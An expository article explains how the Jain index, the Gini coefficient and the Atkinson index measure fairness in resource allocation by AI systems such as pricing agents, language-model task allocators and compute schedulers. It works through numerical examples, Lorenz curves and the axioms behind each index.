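# Gini, Jain and Atkinson indices as measures of fairness in AI-mediated resource allocation

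## Allocations, learning agents and what an inequality index does

The Jain index, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index measure how evenly a group shares some quantity. Each turns a list of amounts into one number, which is at one end of its scale when all the amounts are equal. Economists have long used such measures to compare income distributions, and network engineers to check whether the users of a shared line get similar service. More recently, AI researchers have used them to judge programs that set prices, assign work or ration computing time.

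Many of these programs are learning agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nobody specified in advance who should get how much, so people usually find out whether a learning agent shares resources evenly by running it and measuring the result.

### Three allocators

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, trained an agent to set prices in a simulated fish market. In their main simulations, eight harvesters draw on four fish stocks and sell the catch to eight classes of buyers. At each time-step the agent observes the fishing effort, the remaining stocks, the buyers' budgets and an estimate of how much the buyers value the fish, then sets four prices. The agent's *policy*, the rule that maps observations to prices, is a small neural network. After each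 step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Danassis and colleagues built the reward from the harvesters' earnings, the buyers' satisfaction, the state of the stocks and a fairness index, with adjustable weights. Training took 2,400 *episodes*, or complete runs of the market, each lasting 500 steps, or fewer if a stock ran out.

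A language model can allocate resources without being trained for the task. Its policy then depends on its general training and on the instructions and recent history in its prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 large models as allocators of this kind. Each had to hand out a sequence of questions and mathematics problems to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. A task stands for a work opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off. If a recipient fails, the allocator passes the task to another, up to a limit. Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks so that the same recipients stay strong throughout a run. The allocator therefore has to choose between favouring a few recipients, which can get more correct answers for the money spent, and spreading the work more evenly.

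The third case is computing quota. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 AI agents that share 1,000 units of quota. The scheduler gives each agent quota in proportion to the value of the data it has contributed, up to whatever remains under the agent's personal cap. It follows a fixed formula and does not learn, but an inequality index applies to its output in the same way. *A Reinforcement Learning-Driven Task Scheduling Algorithm for Multi-Tenant Distributed Systems* (2025) describes a learned scheduler that serves several customers on shared machines and has a fairness term in its reward. Its Jain index reached 0.94 and stayed above 0.9 at three levels of load.

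### The allocation vector

In all of these cases, the index takes as input an allocation vector x = (x1, ..., xN), which lists what each of N agents receives. These "agents" are the recipients, such as harvesters or customers, and the learning agent that does the allocating usually has no entry. In the running example, four agents share 40 units and receive (4, 8, 12, 16). The units could be tasks, hours of computing time or thousands of dollars.

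Anyone using an index must decide what goes into the list and over what period to add it up. *FairTest* (2026), a paper on finding unfair behaviour in systems of several learning agents, uses each agent's total reward over an episode and counts the episode as a fairness failure if its Jain index is at or below a chosen threshold. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, keep a running total instead, so that the allocator can consult it before each decision. In their framework, an entry can also represent a group, which helps when individuals come and go, as drivers do in a ride-sharing service. Du and colleagues first divide each agent's quota by its contribution, so an agent with twice the contribution and twice the quota of the others counts as having received the same as they did.

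Once the vector is fixed, the index maps it to a single number, and indices can differ widely in how much fairer they make one vector look than another. Lan's encyclopedia article *Fairness* compares (1, 2, 3) with (1, 10, 100). The ratio of the smallest share to the largest is 0.33 for the first vector and 0.01 for the second, so the first looks 33 times as fair. The Jain index is 0.86 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so the first looks about twice as fair. Both measures rank the first vector as fairer, but there is no reason to treat either 33 or 2 as the true ratio.

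Reducing N numbers to one also loses information, some of which may matter a great deal. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) describes six applicants for a subsidy, whose needs are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 30. In one outcome, they receive 30, 20, 10, 30, 20 and 10 respectively, so the two with the least need get three times what they require and the two with the most need get a third. If each applicant instead received exactly what they needed, the list would hold the same six numbers in a different order. The Jain index would therefore still be 0.86, and the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index would not change either.

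An index computed on amounts alone thus does not record who received which share or why. It omits need, effort, prior agreement and past wrongs unless the analyst builds them into the entries, as Du and colleagues do with contributions. This is one reason for the objection that equal is not the same as fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Like Us?* that no single criterion of fairness is universally accepted.

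### Three indices from three fields

The Jain index comes from network engineering. Raj Jain and two colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation proposed it in 1984 for shared computer systems. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced the Gini coefficient in 1912, and it has since become the most familiar measure of income inequality.

The third index comes from welfare economics, the study of how good outcomes are for the people in them. Atkinson (1970) proposed measuring inequality by how much welfare a society loses because of it. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) argues that this approach is valuable because it makes value judgements explicit, summarising them in a social welfare function (a formula that scores a whole distribution). Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors credit the 1970 paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and add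 that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) applies all three indices to goods such as credibility on online platforms. It describes the Jain index as a measure of overall evenness, the Gini coefficient as the average disparity between pairs of agents, and the Atkinson index as the fraction of the average share that a society would be willing to give up in return for equality. That fraction depends on the inequality aversion ε, a parameter chosen by the analyst that sets how much weight the smallest shares get. The Atkinson figures below use ε = 1, as Danassis and colleagues did.

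The indices also run in opposite directions, which often causes confusion. The Jain index rises to 1 as shares become equal, while the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index fall to 0. For (4, 8, 12, 16), the Jain index is 0.833, the Gini coefficient 0.250 and the Atkinson index 0.115. The simplest remedy is to subtract the Gini and Atkinson values from 1, which gives equality scores of 0.750 and 0.885. Like the Jain index, these scores rise as shares become more equal and reach 1 at perfect equality. Mendez and Kampik convert the Gini coefficient this way, and Shi and colleagues report their fairness results as 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

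Some papers convert the Gini coefficient to an equality score without saying so. Danassis and colleagues define an allocation as fair if the Gini coefficient is 0, yet they report scores of 0.98 for Jain, 0.94 for Gini and 0.99 for Atkinson for the harvesters and describe the outcome as fair. The Gini figure must be an equality score, since the coefficient cannot exceed 0.875 with eight harvesters.

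On every equality score, higher means more equal and the maximum is 1, but a given value does not mean the same thing on each index. The running example scores from 0.750 to 0.885, depending on the index. Scores for simple rules in the same setting also help with interpretation. In the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, an allocator that picks recipients at random scores 0.817 on the Gini-based scale, because chance alone leaves some recipients with more tasks than others. A rule that always picks the recipient with the fewest tasks so far scores 0.959. It falls short of 1 partly because the 50 tasks in each run cannot be divided evenly among 12 recipients. If every task succeeded at the first attempt, the most even split would give four tasks each to ten recipients and five each to the other two, for a score of 0.967.

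### Four shared properties

When every share is positive, the three indices have in common four properties that economists generally expect of any measure of inequality. The running example, with equality scores of 0.833 (Jain), 0.750 (Gini) and 0.885 (Atkinson), is enough to check each property.

*Anonymity* means that an index depends only on the amounts, not on who receives them. If the four agents swap places and receive (16, 4, 12, 8), the scores remain 0.833, 0.750 and 0.885. Kumar and Yeoh call this impartiality and present it as equal treatment of the agents. It is also why the indices cannot distinguish the two subsidy outcomes above.

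The *transfer principle*, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle after the British economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, requires measured inequality to fall when a richer agent gives a little to a poorer one and the two do not swap ranks. If the agent with 16 gives 2 units to the agent with 4, the allocation becomes (6, 8, 12, 14) and the scores rise to 0.909, 0.825 and 0.948.

The principle determines the direction of the change but not its size. If the 2 units go from the agent with 12 to the agent with 8 instead, the allocation becomes (4, 10, 10, 16). The scores rise again, to 0.847 (Jain), 0.775 (Gini-based) and 0.894 (Atkinson-based), but by much less. The transfer between the extremes raises the Gini-based score three times as much as the one in the middle, the Jain index about five times as much, and the Atkinson-based score about seven times as much. The proviso about positive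 shares matters here too, because if one agent has nothing, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 stays at its maximum when units move between two of the others.

*Scale invariance* means that multiplying every share by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged. The allocation (40, 80, 120, 160) has the same scores as (4, 8, 12, 16). A researcher can therefore switch from dollars to cents, or from the total reward over an episode to the average per step, without changing the index.

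The drawback is that the indices take no account of how much there is to share. The allocation (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) also has the same scores, although everyone receives only a tenth as much. Lan points out that an allocation that leaves part of the resource unused can score as well on such a measure as one that uses all of it. For this reason, researchers seldom rely on an inequality index alone. Shi and colleagues multiply their equality score by the return on the money spent, and Danassis and colleagues include earnings and fish stocks as separate terms in the reward.

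*Replication invariance* means that the scores don't change when a group is copied exactly. If two identical groups of four merge into one group of eight, with shares (4, 4, 8, 8, 12, 12, 16, 16), the scores stay at 0.833, 0.750 and 0.885. Without this property, it would be hard to compare the markets of 8 and 12 harvesters that Danassis and colleagues simulated. The property covers only exact copies, so the scores may well change if a single newcomer joins the group.

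### The Lorenz curve

An index gives a single number. The Lorenz curve, which the American economist Max Lorenz published in 1905, is the standard way to show more of the distribution while keeping the four properties. It plots, against p, the share of the total that the poorest fraction p of the agents hold.

In the running example, the poorest agent holds 4 of the 40 units (0.10 of the total), the poorest two hold 12 (0.30), the poorest three hold 24 (0.60), and all four hold 40 (1.00). The Lorenz curve starts at zero and joins these points with straight lines. Under perfect equality, the poorest quarter holds a quarter of the total and the poorest half holds half, so the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the allocation, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

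| Allocation | Poorest 1/4 | Poorest 1/2 | Poorest 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (6, 8, 12, 14) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| (4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The construction also helps explain the four properties. Sorting the agents removes their names. Expressing amounts as shares of the total removes the effect of scale, and expressing the number of agents as a fraction removes the effect of group size. A transfer from richer to poorer lifts the curve. When the agent with 16 units gave 2 to the agent with 4, each of the three inner points rose by 0.05, which is 2 divided by the total of 40.

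If the Lorenz curve of one allocation lies above that of another along its whole length, as (6, 8, 12, 14) does over (4, 8, 12, 16), all three indices rank the first allocation as more equal. If the curves cross, the indices may rank the allocations differently. Atkinson traced this to the different weights that summary measures give to transfers at different points of the distribution.

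## The Jain index: equality measured by squared shares

The Jain index compares the square of the total with the sum of the squared shares:

J = (Σx)² / (N Σx²)

For the allocation (4, 8, 12, 16), the total is 40 and its square is 1,600. The squared shares are 16, 64, 144 and 256, which add up to 480. With four agents, the Jain index is J = 1,600 / (4 × 480) = 0.833.

When the total is fixed, J depends only on the sum of squares, so the effect of moving a small amount from one agent to another depends on the gap between them, not on their position in the distribution. J rises to 0.844 whether the agent with 8 units gives 1 to the agent with 4 or the agent with 16 gives 1 to the agent with 12. The Jain index therefore does not reflect the view that a unit matters more to the poorest agent.

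Mendez and Kampik describe the Jain index as widely used for sharing network capacity, balancing load across machines and controlling congestion. They regard the Gini coefficient as closer to social applications.

### Four requirements and a choice of exponent

When Raj Jain, Dah-Ming Chiu and William Hawe proposed the index in 1984, many engineers classed a network as either fair or unfair. Others measured fairness with a number but disagreed about whether to equalise delay, throughput (the amount of data delivered per second) or some other quantity. Jain, Chiu and Hawe left this choice to the analyst, who can also divide each share by what the user is entitled to. Their formula measures only how equal the resulting numbers are.

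The formula was meant to meet four requirements. *Throughput Fairness Index* (Jain, Durresi and Babic, 1999) restates them for an industry forum on network standards, using three connections that carry 1, 3 and 5 megabits per second.

*Population-size independence* means that the index works for any number of users, including two. *Scale and metric independence* is another name for scale invariance. The variance is not scale-invariant, because it becomes a million times larger when the engineer switches from megabits to kilobits.

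*Boundedness* means that the index J lies between 0 and 1 (and never falls below 1/N), so people can read it as a percentage. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, has no such fixed range, and Jain and colleagues ask how anyone would interpret a value of 359. The example is somewhat extreme, because the CV of non-negative shares cannot exceed √(N − 1), so a value of 359 would require at least 128,882 users.

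*Continuity* means that any slight change in the allocation changes the index. Jain and colleagues reject the ratio of the smallest share to the largest because it fails this requirement. If three connections get 1, 3 and 5 megabits and the middle one rises to 4, the ratio stays at 1/5, while J rises from 0.771 to 0.794. "Continuity" is an odd name, because the ratio is continuous in the mathematical sense. The ratio's weakness is that it ignores every share between the smallest and the largest.

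Many formulas meet all four requirements. Jain, Chiu and Hawe pointed out that any power r greater than 1 could replace the squares, with the index equal to the r-th power of the mean divided by the average of the shares' r-th powers. For the running example, r = 3 gives 0.625 instead of 0.833. They preferred r = 2 because, when k of N users split everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index equals k/N, the fraction of users who received something. The general formula gives (k/N) to the power r − 1 in this case, so if 10 users out of 100 share everything, the index is 0.1 at r = 2 but 0.01 at r = 3.

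*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) objects that the 1984 report presented the Jain index without deriving it or showing mathematically why it measures fairness. *Equitable Routing* (2024), which studies how to divide stops among vehicles so that their routes have similar lengths, makes the same criticism and offers a foundation for the index in linear algebra.

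If the shares are the coordinates of an arrow, an equal allocation points along the diagonal where all coordinates are equal. J is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that diagonal, and the angle is about 24 degrees in the running example. Both papers define a fairness parameter that converts one-to-one into a minimum value of J, so a planner can require a certain level of equality while minimising something else, such as cost.

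### The link to the coefficient of variation

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N² turns J into the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares. The mean of the squares always equals the squared mean plus the variance (here the average squared distance from the mean). It follows that

J = mean² / (mean² + variance) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

In the running example, the mean is 10 and the variance is (36 + 4 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 20. CV² is therefore 20/100 = 0.2, and J = 1/1.2 = 0.833, as before.

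J and the CV thus contain the same information and always rank allocations from most to least equal in the same order. Unlike the CV, J is higher when the allocation is more equal, and it stays within a fixed range.

*Convergence Properties of PF-Exec* (2026) uses this relationship to analyse a load-balancing system. Within its normal operating range, the system works to reduce a quantity proportional to the variance of the loads, but it reports J to its users. The paper proves that any change that lowers this quantity raises J if the mean load is fixed. The mean must be fixed because J depends on the size of the variance relative to the mean. The allocation (10, 14) has a variance of 4 and a J of 0.973, while (1, 3) has a variance of only 1 but a J of 0.8, because its gap is larger relative to its mean.

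### Reading J as the fraction of users served

Jain (1994), in *Fairness: How to Measure Quantitatively?*, reported that most people find "90% fair" easier to understand than a variance in squared units. If k of N users each receive an equal part of a total T and the rest receive nothing, the sum of squares is k × (T/k)² = T²/k, so J = k/N, the fraction of users who receive anything. For example, when 80% of the connections get the same throughput and 20% get nothing, J is 0.8.

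However, we cannot infer from J alone that some agents share equally and the rest get nothing. In the running example, all four agents get something and no two get the same amount, yet J is 0.833, which would correspond to 3.33 agents sharing equally and the remainder getting nothing.

Jain's 1994 paper contains another such case. Three connections should ideally get 100, 40 and 15 megabits per second but actually get 50, 30 and 75. They receive 0.5, 0.75 and 5 times their targets, which gives a J of 0.504, so the paper calls the scheme 50.4% fair. Every connection gets some bandwidth, though, and the score is low mostly because the third gets five times its target.

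Very different distributions can have the same J even in large groups. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), a paper on coordination among many agents, uses the law of large numbers to show that as the group grows, J approaches the squared mean of the underlying distribution divided by its mean square. For an exponential distribution, in which small shares are common and large ones rare, that value is 0.5. A large group in which half the members get nothing and the other half share equally also scores 0.5, so a reader cannot tell from J alone whether half the group received nothing.

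It is safer to multiply J by N and read the result as an effective number of equal recipients. In the running example this is 3.33, so by this measure the allocation is as concentrated as if 3.33 agents shared everything equally. Lan notes that statisticians sometimes call fairness measures diversity indices, and an effective number is a common way to express diversity.

J is also fairly insensitive to starvation. *Design Rules for Low-Latency Multipath Congestion Control* (2026) compares it with total utility, the sum of each data flow's benefit from its rate, using random allocations among 3 to 50 flows. A flow counts as starved if it gets less than 1% of the mean. When J is above 0.8, the two measures agree closely. At lower values, total utility tends to penalise starvation more heavily than J does.

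### Small differences near equality

Because J depends on the square of the CV, it changes little when shares are nearly equal. Suppose one user gets 70% of what they request and another gets 90%. Most people would notice the difference, but J = 1.6² / (2 × (0.49 + 0.81)) = 0.985. The table shows the same effect for two agents who divide 100 units.

| Division | CV | J |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0 | 1 |
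| (45, 55) | 0.1 | 0.990 |
| (40, 60) | 0.2 | 0.962 |
| (30, 70) | 0.4 | 0.862 |
| (20, 80) | 0.6 | 0.735 |
| (0, 100) | 1 | 0.5 |

Moving the first 10 units away from equality lowers J by 0.038. Moving the next 10 lowers it by 0.100.

A score as high as 0.98 is therefore possible even when one agent receives much less than the others. Suppose that one of eight agents receives a fraction d less than the mean and the other seven share the difference equally, so that each of them is d/7 above the mean. The squared CV is then d²/7. Setting J to 0.98 gives CV² = 0.0204 and d = 0.38, so the first agent receives 38% less than the mean and about 41% less than each of the others.

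The same score could also mean that four agents are 14% above the mean and four are 14% below it, or that one agent is 38% above the mean and the other seven are slightly below. Shortfalls and surpluses of equal size count equally because squaring removes the sign. Danassis and colleagues reported a J of 0.98 for their eight harvesters, but readers cannot tell from that figure alone which pattern the market produced.

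High J scores are easier to compare when converted back into the CV, using CV = √(1/J − 1). The learned scheduler for shared machines kept J above 0.9, which corresponds to a CV below 33%, and reached 0.94, a CV of about 25%. Even a rise in J from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the CV from 14% to 10%.

### Whose gains raise the index

A transfer leaves the total unchanged. In many systems, however, an allocator can give one agent more without taking from the others, for example by using spare capacity. Whether J then rises depends on who gets the extra.

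A small increase in one agent's share raises J if that share is below Σx²/Σx and lowers J if it is above, as differentiating J with respect to the share shows. Jain, Chiu and Hawe called this threshold the *fair allocation mark*. It equals the mean multiplied by 1 + CV², so it is higher than the mean whenever shares differ. In the running example, the mark is 480/40 = 12 and the mean is 10. Giving one extra unit to the agent with 4 raises J from 0.833 to 0.859, and giving it to the agent with 8 instead raises J to 0.846. The agent with 12 is exactly at the mark, so a very small increase barely changes J, and a whole unit lowers it slightly, to 0.832. Giving the unit to the agent with 16 lowers J to 0.819.

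The mark moves further above the mean as the allocation becomes more unequal. In (1, 1, 15, 23) the mean is again 10, but the mark is 18.9. Giving 3 units to the agent with 15, who already has 50% more than the mean, raises J from 0.529 to 0.541, even though the two agents with 1 unit each gain nothing and their share of the total shrinks.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe also used the mark to describe how users might perceive an allocation. Each user divides their own share by the mark, and J is the average of these ratios. In the running example the ratios are 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1.33, and their average is 0.833. This interpretation is somewhat strained because it implies that the richest agent finds the allocation 133% fair.

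Because giving an agent more can lower J, taking units away and wasting them can raise it. Cutting the 16-unit share to 9.33 without giving the difference to anyone raises J to 0.893, the highest value possible without changing the other three shares. Legrand and Touati (2007), in *How to measure efficiency?*, identify this as a flaw. An allocation that maximises J may leave room to give someone more without giving anyone else less, in which case it is not *Pareto optimal*.

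J can also conflict with *max-min fairness*, a standard that network engineers often use. It gives priority to the worst-off user, then to the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose a slow line limits one user to 2 units, while another user could have up to 10. Max-min fairness gives them 2 and 10, for a J of 0.692. Limiting the second user to 2 would raise J to 1 but help nobody.

### The family of Lan and co-authors

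Another way to justify an index is to state general conditions, called axioms, and find which formulas satisfy them. Tian Lan and co-authors did this in a 2009 preprint, *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness*. The published version, *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation* (Lan, Kao and colleagues, 2010), derives a family of measures from five axioms and shows that the Jain index, entropy and α-fairness are special cases.

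*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) sets out the axioms. The first is continuity, in the ordinary mathematical sense. The second is scale invariance, which Lan and colleagues call homogeneity. The third, asymptotic saturation, requires that adding one more recipient to an equal allocation make less and less proportional difference to the score as the group grows. The fifth requires the score for two users to fall as the gap between their allocations widens.

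The fourth axiom, irrelevance of partition, constrains the fairness measure most. When an analyst splits the users into two groups, the overall score must equal the score for the two group totals multiplied by a weighted average of the scores within the groups. The analyst chooses a function that determines the type of average.

If that function is a power with exponent β, and the weights take a suitable form, the axioms lead to the following formula, in which each p is an agent's share of the total:

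f = ± (Σ p^(1−β))^(1/β)

The sign is positive for β below 1 and negative for β above 1. At β = −1, the formula becomes 1/Σp², which is N times the Jain index. In the running example, the values of p are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squares sum to 0.3, so f = 3.33. Splitting the agents into (4, 8) and (12, 16) gives the same value. The group totals of 12 and 28 give f = 1.724, the weighted average of f within the groups is 1.933, and their product is 3.33.

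| β | Measure | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (4, 8, 12, 16) | (0, 0, 20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Based on cubes | 4 | 3.16 | 2 |
| −1 | N × Jain index | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Approaching 0 | Exponential of entropy | 4 | 3.60 | 2 |
| 2 | Linked to α-fairness, α = 2 | −4 | −4.56 | −∞ |

*Entropy* measures how evenly a total is spread by averaging the logarithms of the shares. *α-fairness* is a rule for choosing an allocation by maximising the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α), or the sum of logarithms when α = 1. At α = 0, the rule maximises the total, and as α increases it approaches max-min fairness. When β = α, the sum of x^(1−α) equals the total raised to the power 1 − α, multiplied by the absolute value of f raised to the power α. The α-fairness score therefore separates into one factor for the total and another for how evenly the agents share it. The last row of the table shows why some utility scores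 drop so sharply when an agent receives nothing. At β = 2, a single zero share sends the measure to minus infinity, whereas it only lowers the Jain index.

The family weakens the 1984 argument for squares, because every member with β below 1 gives a score of k when k agents share equally and the others get nothing. Dividing by N gives k/N, the property for which Jain, Chiu and Hawe chose r = 2. A measure based on cubes has this property too, once the analyst takes a square root. The axioms also leave the analyst to choose β. Lan and colleagues present this freedom as useful because it yields a generalised Jain index with adjustable sensitivity.

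The family departs from the usual economic approach in how it treats growing populations. When β is below 1, an equal allocation among N agents scores N. This is consistent with the saturation axiom, because the ratio between successive scores, (N + 1)/N, approaches 1, but it violates replication invariance. Merging two copies of the running example doubles f from 3.33 to 6.67 but leaves J unchanged, because dividing by N cancels the growth. The undivided measure is useful for finding how many agents effectively share the resource, and J for comparing how evenly groups of different sizes share it.

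## The Gini coefficient: equality measured by pairwise gaps and ranks

The Jain index squares each share, so one very large share can dominate the result. The Gini coefficient uses no squares. It takes the agents two at a time and adds up the gaps between their shares:

G = Σ|xi − xj| / (2N Σx)

The sum covers all ordered pairs, so it includes each gap twice. In the allocation (4, 8, 12, 16), three pairs of agents are 4 units apart, two pairs are 8 apart and one pair is 12 apart. These gaps add up to 40, or 80 when counted twice. The total allocation is also 40, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320 and G = 80/320 = 0.25.

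To see what 0.25 means, draw one agent at random, put it back and draw again. The expected gap between the two shares is 2G times the mean. In the running example the mean is 10 and the expected gap is 80/16 = 5 units, or half the mean. (If the two agents must be different, the expected gap is larger by a factor of N/(N − 1), which makes it 6.67.)

In the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, the random allocator's score of 0.817 corresponds to a G of 0.183, so two recipients drawn at random differed on average by about 37% of the mean number of tasks. The average difference was about 8% of the mean under the rule that always picked the recipient with the fewest tasks.

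The average gap is older than the coefficient. *How Has the Literature on Gini's Index Evolved* (Xu, 2004) notes that F. R. Helmert and other German writers discussed it in the 1870s. Gini wrote his book in Italian, and English-speaking economists learned of his work after he described it in a short article in 1921.

### Why areas and ranks give the same number

The second form of G is the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal, which is 0.5. For the running example, the curve has heights of 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.00 at equal intervals. The four strips under it have areas of 0.0125, 0.05, 0.1125 and 0.2, which add up to 0.375. That leaves 0.125 between the curve and the diagonal, so G = 0.125/0.5 = 0.25.

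The third form uses ranks. Sort the agents from poorest (i = 1) to richest (i = N), and multiply each share by a number that depends only on its rank:

G = Σ(2i − N − 1)xi / (N Σx)

| Rank | Share | Pairs in which it is larger | Pairs in which it is smaller | Multiplier | Share × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −12 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −8 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
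| 4 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 48 |

The last column adds up to 40, and G = 40 / (4 × 40) = 0.25.

The table also shows why the rank and pairwise forms agree. Each gap is the larger share minus the smaller one. The agent at rank i has the larger share in i − 1 pairs and the smaller share in N − i pairs, so its share has a coefficient of (i − 1) − (N − i) = 2i − N − 1 in the sum of the gaps.

The Lorenz curve gives the same multipliers. It rises by agent i's fraction of the total across that agent's own strip, so the fraction counts half there and fully in each of the N − i strips that follow. Each strip is 1/N wide, so the area under the curve is the sum of the agents' fractions, each multiplied by (N − i + ½)/N. Doubling this area and subtracting the result from 1 gives the rank formula.

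The rank form is the quickest to compute because it uses one sorted list instead of every pair of agents. A group of 500 agents has 124,750 pairs.

The pairwise form is useful for finding the allocation with the lowest G. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, show how to turn this into a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. They first rescale the shares so that the mean is 1, which removes the division by the total. They then replace each gap with a new variable that must be at least as large as the difference in either direction. Minimising the sum of these variables makes each one equal to the actual gap. The method works if the other constraints are linear too. Maximising the Jain index requires a quadratic objective instead.

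### The mean multiplied by 1 − G

Multiplying the mean share by 1 − G gives a measure of welfare that reflects both how much there is and how evenly the agents share it. In the running example, it is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. Economists interpret this number as an equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the equal share per agent that would give the same social welfare as the actual allocation. By this measure, giving the four agents 7.5 units each would produce the same welfare as the unequal division of 40 units. G is then the fraction of the total that the group could lose without reducing its welfare if it divided the rest equally.

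The formula for this welfare function is

mean × (1 − G) = Σ(2N − 2i + 1)xi / N²

With four agents, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from poorest to richest. They come from drawing two agents at random, again with replacement, and recording the smaller share. The poorest agent has the recorded share in 7 of the 16 possible draws, the next poorest in 5, then 3, then 1. The average of the smaller share is (7 × 4 + 5 × 8 + 3 × 12 + 1 × 16)/16 = 7.5.

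Xu traces this use of the EDE to Kolm, Atkinson and Amartya Sen, and credits Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson with working it out systematically in 1978 for existing indices, including Gini's. Gini, however, wrote in 1921 that his measure concerned the inequality of income and wealth, not of economic welfare.

Wasting resources can improve G, but it lowers welfare because every weight in the welfare function is positive. Suppose the richest agent's share falls from 16 to 12 and nobody receives the 4 units. G improves from 0.25 to 0.194, but the mean falls to 9 and welfare drops from 7.5 to 7.25.

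Some planners maximise this function directly. Chen and Hooker describe a 2019 model by Eisenhandler and Tzur whose objective is total utility multiplied by 1 − G. This equals the total minus the sum of the gaps divided by N, or 40 − 40/4 = 30 in the running example. The product therefore fixes the rate at which the planner trades total utility for smaller gaps, and Chen and Hooker ask why that rate should suit other applications. They also see a difficulty in adding 1 − G to total utility, because the planner must then choose how to weigh units of utility against a pure number. Danassis and colleagues need a similar weight in their fish market, where the reward adds a fairness index to earnings.

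### What rank weights imply

The welfare function weights each agent by rank, and the poorest of four has a weight of 7/16. An extra unit for this agent therefore adds 7/16 to welfare as long as it remains the poorest, whether it holds almost nothing or nearly as much as the others.

G can stay the same while one agent gains a lot. If the third agent's share in the running example rises from 12 to 16, the allocation becomes (4, 8, 16, 16) and G is still 0.25, because each extra unit adds 1 to the numerator of the rank formula and 4 to the denominator, a ratio equal to G. The Jain index falls from 0.833 to 0.818.

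Ranks also determine how much a transfer changes G. Xu reports a derivation by Stephen Jenkins showing that a small transfer from a higher to a lower rank reduces G in proportion to the difference in rank between giver and receiver. If the ranking stays the same, moving one unit from rank j down to rank i lowers G by 2(j − i)/(N Σx).

This can give surprising results when many agents have similar shares. In the allocation (2, 10, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24), G is 0.220. Moving one unit from the agent with 24 to the agent with 20, four ranks below, lowers G to 0.211. Moving one unit from the agent with 10 to the agent with 2, one rank below, lowers G only to 0.218. The first transfer lowers G four times as much, although the gap it narrows is half as wide and its recipient already has ten times as much as the poorest agent.

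The Gini coefficient is most sensitive where the distribution is most crowded. People often say this is the middle, which is true of many income distributions, but in the seven-agent example it is near the top.

Whether rank weights are reasonable depends on why inequality matters. Sen argued for them in 1973 on the grounds that when two people compare what they have, the one with less may feel worse off, and G adds up the gaps between such pairs. This argument is fairly persuasive for workers who know each other's pay, but weaker for customers of a computing service who never see what others receive. A shortage of computing time probably matters more to those customers than their rank.

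In his 1970 paper, Atkinson argued that the welfare functions implicit in the conventional measures often have properties that few people would accept. He hoped that economists would start by deciding what properties they want. One response has been to make the Gini's rank weights adjustable. Xu mentions a generalised version, the S-Gini, that allows for different degrees of inequality aversion, though its weights still depend on rank.

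### When one region becomes less equal and the whole more equal

Rank weights cause a problem when an analyst divides the agents into groups. Suppose an allocator serves two regions with three agents each. Region A's allocation changes from (20, 30, 70) to (15, 39, 66), while region B's stays at (40, 50, 60), so each region's total is unchanged.

| Index | Region A, before | Region A, after | All six agents, before | All six agents, after |
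|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.216 | 0.202 |
| Atkinson index (ε = 1) | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.093 |
| Jain index | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.874 | 0.880 |

The Gini coefficient shows that region A has become less equal, region B has not changed, and the combined population of the two regions has become more equal. The Atkinson index shows that inequality has risen in region A and in the combined population, while the Jain index shows that it has fallen in both.

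The change in region A amounts to two transfers to its middle agent, 5 units from the poorest agent and 4 from the richest. The Gini coefficient weights each transfer by the number of ranks it crosses. Within the region, both transfers cross one rank, so the 5 units moving up outweigh the 4 moving down, and inequality rises slightly. Among all six agents, the poorest and middle agents of region A are still one rank apart, but the three agents of region B stand between the middle agent and the richest. The transfer from the richest agent therefore crosses four ranks and counts as 4 × 4 = 16, against 5 × 1 = 5 for the other, so G clearly falls.

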